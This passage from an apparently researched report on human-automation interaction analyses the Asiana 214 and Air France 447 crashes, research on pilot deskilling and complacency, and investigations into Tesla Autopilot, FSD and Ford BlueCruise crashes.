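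Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. Sumwalt wrote that "nothing was done" for the 777, which is hard to reconcile with the simulator contractor's statement that he learned about hold from a 2012 update to the 777's manual. Even if the manual described hold, Asiana's training did not cover it, according to the airline's chief 777 pilot.

The crew can be faulted however well they understood the modes, because any of them could have read the airspeed. Asiana's rules also required them to abandon the landing if the approach was unstable at 500 feet, and it was unstable because the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines at idle. Wings Magazine reports that investigators counted 20 to 30 errors by the pilots. However, industry figures cited by the NTSB show that crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to landing. Continuing was a serious error, but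 one that usually does no harm, so it cannot by itself explain why this flight crashed. The main explanation is the lack of thrust, which was due to hold mode.

The crew would probably have saved the aircraft if they had either understood hold correctly or checked the airspeed in time. Woods and Sarter treat such accidents as joint failures of crew and machine. They describe a type that "goes sour" through a series of small problems, each of which somebody could have corrected. The description fits flight 214, but with hindsight it would fit many accidents, which limits how much it explains. It still supports the Board's decision to recommend changes in training, procedures and design.

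### What might prevent a repetition

The evidence is mixed on whether a clearer display of modes would have helped. "HOLD" was on both main displays, but none of the three pilots remembered seeing it appear. Albright doubts that it was conspicuous, because it sits at the top of a crowded display. A more prominent label might have caught a pilot's attention, but the pilot would still have had to work out that HOLD combined with a disconnected autopilot left the speed uncontrolled.

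A warning based on the aircraft's speed and height does not require that reasoning. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but Boeing had designed it for cruising flight. It sounded 11 seconds before impact, almost exactly when it became too late to abandon the landing. An alert at 122 knots would have given the crew another 8 seconds, about twice as long as the instructor took to push the levers forward after the actual alert. If the threshold is too high, though, normal variations in speed will set off false alarms. The NTSB recommended an alert that takes height and engine response time into account as well as speed.

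Simplifying the modes would tackle the problem earlier. If the autothrottle could re-engage automatically from hold mode, the trainee's belief about minimum speed would have been correct. The Board recommended that Boeing develop changes to keep the aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum in every phase of flight. The argument for this is strong in the case of flight 214, but it rests on a reconstruction of one accident rather than on trials with pilots. Any change would also need testing to check that the autothrottle would not add thrust when a pilot had deliberately reduced it.

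Asiana's procedures required callouts, in which one pilot announces a mode and the other confirms it. The trainee did not announce flight level change, and the instructor was probably occupied with the flaps. If the instructor had heard a callout, he might have pointed out that the selected altitude was above the plane. Hold is harder to catch with callouts, because pilots announce the modes they select and nobody had selected hold. To catch it, a crew would have to read out every change on the display, including unexpected ones, at the busiest point of the flight.

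Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn about the automation was "when to click it off". The trainee turned off the autopilot but left the autothrottle on and relied on it. This fits Sarter and Woods's earlier finding that pilots often have trouble moving between intermediate levels of automation, rather than simply between automatic and manual. A pilot who turns off only some of the automation can be unsure which tasks are now his. Turning everything off would have made speed clearly the trainee's job, but it would also have required manual skill, which he had little chance to practise under Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible. After the crash, the airline promised more simulator training in landing without automatic guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have averted crash* (2014).

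The NTSB can only recommend such changes. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) it asked the FAA to require better training on the 777's autothrottle modes, including a demonstration of when they give no protection against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the aircraft controls its speed, and for design requirements for low-energy alerts. By then the FAA had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often and had introduced a requirement for training in manual flying. The regulators' concern about the autothrottle after the 2010 test flight had led to clearer manuals for the 787, but the autothrottle's logic had not changed, so pilots still had to remember the exception.

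## Air France flight 447: taking over with the wrong response

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots knew from an alarm that their autopilot had stopped, whereas the trainee on flight 214 believed that the automation was still controlling his speed. One of the Air France pilots took the controls at once, but he then raised the nose so far that the aircraft was stalling within a minute.

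### From cruise to stall

Search teams raised the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the captain had left the cockpit for a rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The junior of the two remaining co-pilots was flying, and the senior one was monitoring. The aircraft was flying at night at 35,000 feet, in light turbulence at the top of a cloud layer.

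Ice crystals then probably blocked the *pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings the computers use to calculate airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The aircraft began to roll to the right, and the junior co-pilot moved his stick to the left and back. As he tried to correct the roll, he moved the stick almost from one sideways stop to the other. Within about ten seconds, his pulling back had also raised the nose from about 2.5 degrees in cruise to 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which is possible at that height only by giving up speed.

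The senior co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The junior co-pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 02:10:51 a stall warning began to sound continuously, and the junior co-pilot set full thrust and pulled back on the stick again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. It was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute when the captain returned, less than a minute after the warning began. It hit the sea at 02:14:28.

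A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. This differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. At the last recorded moment the nose was 16 degrees up, but the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward, so its path sloped down at about 45 degrees. If the wind was light, the air was meeting the wings at about 60 degrees. The stall warning had started at about 6 degrees. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose, even with full thrust.

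The original fault had ended long before the crash. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. All the displays then showed 185 knots. The stall later caused the speed readings to fail again.

### What changed when the autopilot disconnected

In its *normal law*, the A330's flight-control software prevents a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. This protection depends on reliable speed readings. When the readings disagreed, the computers switched to an *alternate law* without this protection. This was an indirect mode change, like the one on flight 214, and the screen showed it among several other messages. A pilot who thought normal law still applied could have dismissed a stall warning as impossible.

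The alternate law also removed a physical clue that the aircraft was losing speed. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who tries to hold height while slowing down has to pull back more and more. In alternate law, the A330 could slow down and stall without the pilot having to do this.

The stall warning made lowering the nose, the correct action, seem to cause the problem and pulling back seem to fix it. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stopped. It was therefore silent in the deepest part of the stall and started again when the junior co-pilot lowered the nose. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

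The flight director was also running a routine in the wrong situation. Its crossbars had disappeared from the displays when the airspeed readings failed. They reappeared four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, in a mode that guided the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes switching the flight director off, but neither co-pilot called for that procedure.

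### What the recorders show and what they leave open

The recorders captured the stick movements, the warnings and the conversation, but not the reasons for what the pilots did. BEA usually offers several explanations as possibilities.

| What the recorders establish | What investigators inferred |
|---|---|
| The junior co-pilot pulled back from the first seconds | He was startled, or was reacting to a displayed loss of about 300 feet, or was acting on an earlier wish to climb |
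| Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded | They did not take it in, or they thought it was false |
| He set full thrust and raised the nose after it began | He recalled a take-off procedure, or followed the crossbars, or was undoing a recent reduction in thrust |
| He later said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes | He thought the aircraft was flying too fast |

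The recorders did not store the speed on the junior co-pilot's display or the position of his crossbars, so investigators had to calculate what he probably saw. The claim that he followed the crossbars is therefore based on his recorded inputs, an estimate of what his display showed, and a guess about what he was paying attention to.

Other crews' responses offer some evidence on the second row of the table. BEA compared 17 similar events and found that pilots had noticed the stall warning but that many had thought it inconsistent with the situation. The crew of flight 447 may have thought so too. But an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, so they may never have registered the new sound.

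### A take-off response at cruising height

Investigators suggested that the junior co-pilot might have remembered the 12.5-degree pitch from the take-off stall-warning procedure and kept to it, forgetting that it was meant for another phase of flight. Near the ground, a crew needs to avoid losing height and has plenty of thrust in reserve, but at 38,000 feet the engines have little thrust to spare and the aircraft can safely lose a lot of height.

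His training makes this plausible. Four months earlier he had practised the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but the exercise took place in a climb just after take-off. The simulated aircraft stayed in normal law, and no alarm sounded. He had done his simulator training on stalls while learning to fly the A320, at about 10,000 feet, and trainees in such exercises expected the stall warning. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying at high altitude.

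However, the hypothesis explains only part of what he did. He began pulling back before any stall warning sounded, so a stall procedure cannot account for the first climb. The nose also rose past 12.5 degrees, to 16. His later attempts to slow down fit a fear of flying too fast, which would call for a different response. BEA concluded that he was mixing responses to two opposite problems. Its list of causes includes the lack of high-altitude training but not the remembered take-off value.

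If he did apply the take-off response, it was an unusual "strong but wrong" error, because he had not used the routine often. It may have come to mind because he had practised nothing that fitted the situation better.

The large, repeated nose-up inputs were the unusual feature of flight 447. The crew's failure to call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure does not by itself explain the crash, because crews in the 17 similar events seldom called for it either. Air France pilots had reported nine such incidents on A330s and A340s in the year before the accident, and the airline later found six more. In the incidents the airline identified, the nose stayed between 3 degrees down and 7 degrees up. A pilot who had kept the nose and thrust roughly where they were would probably have had time to work out what else to do.

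### Bainbridge's argument

A quarter of a century before the accident, a psychologist who studied industrial process control had explained why a person taking over from automation might be poorly prepared. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

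1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest.
2. The operator therefore has to monitor the automation and take over when it cannot cope.
3. Something is usually wrong at that point, so taking over demands more skill than ordinary operation.
4. People keep their skills by using them, but the automation has been doing the work.
5. Someone who has only been monitoring also needs time to build up a picture of what the process is doing.

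The operator is therefore least prepared for the work that most needs a person. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because an operator who rarely has to intervene gets little practice.

Flight 447 fits the second premise exactly, since the computers rejected the speed readings and left the flying to the pilots. It fits the third less well, because keeping the aircraft level was not hard in itself. The crew struggled instead to understand the failure, because the screens listed its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not its cause.

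The fourth premise needs changing because the co-pilots had never been taught to fly by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. Bainbridge also anticipated this, warning that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Airlines have to teach such pilots the skill from the beginning, since a refresher only restores a skill that has faded.

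The evidence only partly supports the fifth premise. Before the failure, the co-pilots were discussing the weather, adjusting the radar and steering round a storm. But they were focused on the risk of turbulence, and they never mentioned that ice crystals could take away their speed readings.

### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

One accident cannot show that automation erodes skill in general. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

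In the first part, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. Only 2 of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, yet most flew adequately without them. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48 cases with everything off and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

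When pilots abandoned a landing and steered by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with all automation off. As on flight 214, using some automation could make a pilot's speed control worse than using none.

Pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons, without the computer or its map. All but one could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Four did not set the course for the final approach, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant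 error.

The last part came close to the situation on flight 447. Casner and colleagues switched off the system that warns pilots of instrument failures and then made the instruments fail. In one of these failures, every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed the problem. But 15 also followed the false speeds until they set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

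The simulator pilots first responded to the stall warning much better than the junior co-pilot on flight 447 did. Fourteen lowered the nose, although only five added thrust. The comparison is limited because the 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, which is harder to miss than a voice among other alarms, and because the simulator pilots knew they were taking part in a test. Still, the result suggests that pilots can recognise a stall warning without understanding the faulty instrument that keeps leading them back to it.

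These findings refine Bainbridge's fourth premise. Hand-eye skills seem to last if a pilot once learned them well, while the ability to keep track of the flight and diagnose problems seems to fade faster. A 1971 experiment found the same difference in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. But Casner and colleagues had no record of these pilots' earlier performance and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so some of the errors could come from an unfamiliar airport or a silent colleague instead of lost skill. The same uncertainty affects claims that doctors who use AI suffer *deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on automation.

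Casner and colleagues thought that pilots might keep their mental skills by following along while the automation works. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is also unclear whether mind-wandering caused the errors, because a pilot who is losing track of the flight may find it harder to concentrate.

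### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Bainbridge's argument suggests a general trade-off: automating more of the work improves normal operation but leaves people less able to cope when the system fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its *degree of automation*, which is higher if the system covers later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

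As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and handled failures worse. This harm was most likely when a system chose actions for people instead of only helping them interpret information.

A designer cannot decide how much to automate from such a result alone, because the choice also depends on how often failures occur and how much harm they do. Suppose that a higher degree of automation reduces routine errors from 2 per cent of cases to 1 per cent, but raises the chance of mishandling a failure from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. If all errors are equally harmful, the higher degree is better as long as failures make up less than about 3 per cent of cases. If a mishandled failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a routine error, the higher degree is better only if failures occur in fewer than about 1 in 30,000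 cases.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study people in complex process control, doubt that designers can use such experiments for prediction at all. They argue that complex systems are different in kind from simple ones, and that the behaviour of complex systems emerges from many interactions nobody can foresee. They therefore think researchers should study realistic work and draw design principles from it, instead of deducing performance from a general rule. Their own experiments with realistic process control did not show the predicted trade-off.

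That is a serious challenge, because designers would want to apply the rule in realistic settings. But failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Realistic simulators need trained operators, who are scarce, and their teamwork and procedures may compensate for harm that would appear in a person working alone. If so, the trade-off could be real but weaker in a well-staffed control room than in a laboratory, and designers would still need to know which setting a new system resembles.

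They also argue that experimenters define "automation failure" too narrowly. In a typical experiment, an aid that has been working gives a wrong answer or stops, and the participant has to notice and take over. By that definition, arguably neither flight 447 nor flight 214 had an automation failure. The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected as designed when its inputs became unreliable, and the autothrottle on flight 214 also worked as designed, but neither crew understood the automation. Average results from experiments on simple breakdowns may be a poor guide to such cases.

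One defence of the experiments is that a narrow definition of "failure" makes their results comparable. If the term covers every confusing interaction between people and machines, almost any accident will count as a failure, and researchers will struggle to say what would prove them wrong. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model against a different critic, David Kaber, who had questioned its usefulness for design. Wickens argues that researchers can answer some of these concerns by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. These changes may keep the model useful as a summary of what to watch for, but they do not explain the missing trade-off in process control. Because supporters can adjust the model in both directions, researchers need to test it against new predictions.

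### Practice, surprise and clearer displays

BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require regular exercises in flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. These exercises would address a gap in training that the records clearly show. Casner and colleagues think that practice with the autopilot off but the flight director on is probably not enough, because a pilot who follows the crossbars is still relying on the computer to work out what to do. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said they at least sometimes flew this way.

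Manual practice also does little to help pilots diagnose failures. The seven pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments during their airline's regular training did no better on any of the three instrument failures. Because the group was small and the pilots were describing their own training, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those but not to investigate a new one.

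In their training exercise, the flight 447 pilots knew in advance that the speed readings would fail, so they practised the response without first having to discover the problem. They also did not experience the *startle effect*, the shock of a sudden event, which can disrupt both the handling of the aircraft and cooperation between pilots. Trainers can make failures less predictable by varying their timing, cause and symptoms, but pilots will still expect something to go wrong because they go to simulators to practise emergencies.

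To find out whether training for surprise works, researchers would have to give one group of pilots varied, unannounced failures and another group the usual announced ones, then test both months later with a failure neither had practised. A test right after the course would mostly measure memory of the course. Pilots' reports that they feel better prepared would be even weaker evidence, because the crew of flight 447 had also completed the required training.

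Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can rehearse an unforeseen fault, and recommended teaching general strategies along with specific responses. For a pilot in cruise, one such strategy is to keep the nose angle and thrust near their normal values first, then try to identify the fault. This would have helped on flight 447 whatever the cause of the alarms. The pilot still needs to know what is normal for the phase of flight, because a nose angle that suits take-off can stall an aircraft in cruise.

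In November 2008 Air France warned its A330 and A340 pilots about six incidents with failed speed readings, but the warning did not prepare this crew. The bulletin did not repeat the procedure for dealing with such failures. The airline had also decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet, and it modified the first aircraft two days before the accident.

Better displays could reduce how much a startled pilot has to work out. BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator, which would have shown the crew directly that the aircraft was stalling. However, a pilot who has stopped taking in the existing instruments may overlook another one. The flight-control computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the screen showed only which systems had shut down as a result. A message that the airspeeds were unreliable would have required less interpretation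 and pointed the pilots to the right procedure.

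## Driver assistance used on roads it was not designed for

The pilots of flight 447 had to take over because their autopilot disconnected. A driver may get no such prompt, because a car's assistance system can run smoothly on a road it was not designed for. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on a highway at Delray Beach, Florida, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing its path, killing the driver, a 50-year-old man on his way to work. He had switched on Tesla's Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash.

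### Ten seconds on US 441

The Autopilot of 2019 combined a cruise control that slowed for vehicles ahead with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Engineers call such a combination *Level 2*, or partial automation. The system steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the sequence before the impact:

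- **12.3 seconds.** The driver switched on cruise control at 69 miles an hour (111 km/h), on a road with a limit of 55.
- **9.9 seconds.** He switched on Autosteer.
- **7.7 seconds.** From this point on, the car detected no force from his hands on the steering wheel.
- **About 4 seconds.** Another car passed in front of the lorry, which then began to cross. Its driver had slowed at a stop sign but had not stopped.
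- **Impact.** The car hit the trailer at 69 miles an hour. Neither the driver nor the system had braked or steered away.

The Board concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to take evasive action, but the margin was small. Four seconds before the impact the car was about 120 metres away, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 115 metres to stop from that speed.

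Nobody knows what the driver was doing. He was not texting or talking on his phone, and his wife said he was vigilant when using Autopilot. The steering data are weak evidence of inattention, because a driver can rest his hands on the wheel without turning it. The driver's failure to react at all to a lorry across the road is stronger evidence. The Board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

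### The operational design domain

An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, light and speed. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autopilot was designed for limited-access highways (those that vehicles enter and leave by ramps) with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. It was not designed for city streets, sharp bends or bad weather with poor visibility.

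The Board found that US 441 was clearly not the kind of road Autopilot was designed for. It looked rather like a motorway, with two lanes in each direction and a strip of earth between them, but 34 roads and private driveways joined it in the five miles around the crash site, and traffic could cross the central strip in 17 places. Guards at the farm the lorry was leaving estimated that 100 large vehicles used the farm's entrance every day. The car's emergency braking did not compensate, because Tesla had not designed it to react to crossing traffic.

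Autopilot started anyway because its software checked for adequate lane markings but not for the type of road. Tesla argued that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them, and that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive. The argument has some merit, since road type is only a rough guide to danger and a driver may reasonably want steering help on a straight, empty road with junctions. But the driver may not know what the system cannot detect, and people are bad at sustaining the attention that safe use requires.

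The NTSB pointed out that cars could already detect their location and whether the road suited the system. After a similar fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in 2016, it had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It judged the other five companies' responses acceptable, but Tesla did not officially respond.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, told the Board that it had no plans to develop a method for verifying such restrictions, but would act if it found a pattern of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed. This approach avoids prescribing a design before there is evidence of a problem, but that evidence may come from crashes. It also addresses broken equipment better than routines used in the wrong situation, since Autopilot at Delray Beach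 largely worked as Tesla had designed it to. The Board listed Tesla's failure to limit the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method among the contributing factors.

### Why a driver may not notice the misfit

A driver using the automation constantly sees that it can follow a lane, but rarely sees how it handles crossing traffic. The Delray Beach driver had owned the car for about three months and took the same road to work every day. If a lorry pulled out dangerously on 1 in 1,000 such trips, a driver would have about a 95 per cent chance of making 50 trips without meeting one. He might sensibly conclude that the system handles the road well, even though it had never had to respond to a lorry pulling out, the situation that makes the road unsuitable.

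Experience can therefore make a driver more confident without making the system safer. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12 and 52 per cent were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving while the system was on.

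Laboratory evidence that people check automation less when its reliability is constant, an effect called complacency, goes back to *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Over four 30-minute sessions, participants in a simple flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with engine faults. The routine missed some faults, which participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

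Participants with variable automation caught about 82 per cent of the faults that the routine missed, compared with about 33 per cent for those with constant automation. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. It disappeared in a second experiment, in which participants had no other task.

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried a remedy with the same tasks. During the first 40 minutes, participants were poor at detecting faults that the automation missed. The experimenters then had some participants monitor the engine by hand for ten minutes and turned the automation back on. These participants caught significantly more of the missed faults afterwards.

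Ten minutes of manual driving probably would not have helped the Delray Beach driver, who had been steering and controlling his speed himself until seconds before the crash. If he was complacent, his complacency probably came from earlier trips. The experiments also tested whether people notice a fault that a machine has missed, whereas a driver using assistance on a road it was not designed for has to notice that it is unsuitable there before any fault appears.

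The NTSB's 2026 report describes systems that share the steering with the driver and so keep the car less exactly in the middle of the lane. Drivers can feel the imperfection and stay more engaged, but only if the system requires hands on the wheel. Making the steering unreliable every ten minutes would have a stronger version of this effect, but no carmaker would do that to keep drivers alert.

### Checking the driver

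Carmakers can check that the driver is paying attention, or they can prevent the system from being activated on roads it was not designed for. In 2019, Autopilot checked drivers by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. The delay before the first alert depended on speed. At 69 miles an hour it was about 25 seconds, in which the car would travel about 770 metres. At Delray Beach, Autopilot was on for 9.9 seconds before the crash, so the driver could not have received an alert. On the trip that ended in the Williston crash, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

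A camera pointed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of attention. Ford's BlueCruise uses one and allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. The NTSB published its conclusions in March 2026.

In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's central screen. Ford's system alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each glance restarted the count but was too short for him to recognise the stopped car ahead as a hazard. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver had probably been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators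 recreated her position in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

Better rules for the camera could close some of these gaps. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates cars for safety, gives top ratings only to cars that warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, which would have exceeded that limit. But an alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road only briefly. The San Antonio driver had already received two, the second eight seconds before the crash, and had gone back to the screen. The Philadelphia driver had received one 26 seconds before her crash.

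The Board recommended that Ford detect when short distractions add up, distinguish between drivers looking at a phone and looking at the road, and warn drivers sooner. It asked NHTSA to require similar capabilities in all new Level 2 cars. A Ford spokesperson quoted by KTVZ said that the company would seriously consider the recommendations and that the Board had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, Ford has also repeatedly stated that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. Neither point contradicts the Board's criticism, which concerns what the system was designed to allow.

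### Preventing activation outside the domain

Ford already had the restriction that the NTSB had asked Tesla to adopt. Hands-free BlueCruise works only in "Blue Zones", limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. The Board praised this because it does not depend on drivers obeying a manual. A similar limit would have stopped the Tesla driver from using Autosteer on US 441. The lorry would still have pulled out, and he might have hit it even while steering by hand, but he would have had a stronger reason to watch the road.

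Both BlueCruise crashes, however, happened on approved highways. In each, a vehicle had stopped in a traffic lane at night, and the driver of a car ahead had swerved around it moments before the crash. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The automatic emergency brakes did not react either, and Ford told investigators that it would not have expected them to in those conditions.

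| | Delray Beach | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type within the domain | No | Yes | Yes, in a work zone |
| Check on hands | First alert due after about 25 seconds, too late | Not used in hands-free mode | Not used in hands-free mode |
| Check on gaze | None | Short glances restarted the count | Could not tell a phone on the wheel from the road |
| Limit by road type | None, but one would have kept Autosteer off | In place, no effect | In place, no effect |

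A carmaker can narrow the domain further. The Philadelphia driver, who was impaired by alcohol, was travelling at about 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. The Board criticised Ford for permitting hands-free driving in work zones and for letting drivers use BlueCruise without the speed-limiting system already in the car. That system would not have helped much at its loosest setting, which allows 20 miles an hour over the limit. But each added restriction makes driver assistance less useful and may return control to a driver who has stopped paying attention, in which case the car needs to give enough warning for a safe handover.

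Tesla's later changes to Autopilot tightened the checks on drivers but did not confine the system to the roads it was designed for. The Washington Times (2024) reports that NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation from 2021 to 2024 and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot for a software update. Electrek (2024) reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. According to Teslarati, the update included measures for using Autosteer outside controlled-access highways and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

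NHTSA doubted that this was enough, and in April 2024 it opened an inquiry into the remedy. Owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily reverse it, according to Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024). In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. It also listed 20 crashes of updated cars. In five, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by moving the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. This resembles flight 214, where the pilot switched off one part of the automation and was wrong about what the rest would do. Limiting the system to certain types of road would not prevent such a mode error on those roads.

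### Tesla's supervised driving system

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also make turns and handle traffic lights. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. Because FSD operates on many more kinds of road, whether it is within its domain depends more on conditions such as visibility, which can change during a trip.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when glare or dust degrades their view and warn the driver. In these crashes, the software did not recognise the poor conditions or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a newer version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to KSL's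 *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The upgrade reflects serious concern but is not a finding that FSD is defective.

Another investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), tests Tesla's argument that an attentive driver makes the system safe. This preliminary evaluation covers 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars that went through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Some reportedly stopped at a red light and then drove through it. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. If they did not, even a fully attentive driver could not reliably prevent a crash. Many of the reports are complaints from vehicle owners, which the agency had not yet assessed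 when it opened the case.

A crash in October 2026 may have involved both inattention and an unsuitable situation. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active.

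The BlueCruise case is further along because the NTSB has finished investigating both crashes and determined their probable causes. It attributed them mainly to distracted drivers who relied too much on the system, and the Philadelphia crash also to impairment. NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto, and the NTSB's conclusions do not determine whether NHTSA will find a defect.

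Tesla's broader defence is that FSD prevents more crashes than it causes. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's figures as 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, a ratio of about 2.4 to 2.7. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

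Even accurate crash totals can hide a system's poor performance outside the conditions it was designed for. In an invented example, manual drivers have one crash per 10 million miles on motorways and one per 2 million on other roads. An assistance system has the same crash rate on motorways but twice the rate elsewhere. If 95 per cent of the assisted miles and 30 per cent of the manual miles are on motorways, the overall crash rate for manual driving is about 2.6 times that of the system, although the system is no safer on motorways and is worse on other roads. Tesla's real mix of roads may be quite different, but a fair comparison has to match road types and conditions. It also has to count crashes that follow soon after a driver takes over in a difficult situation.

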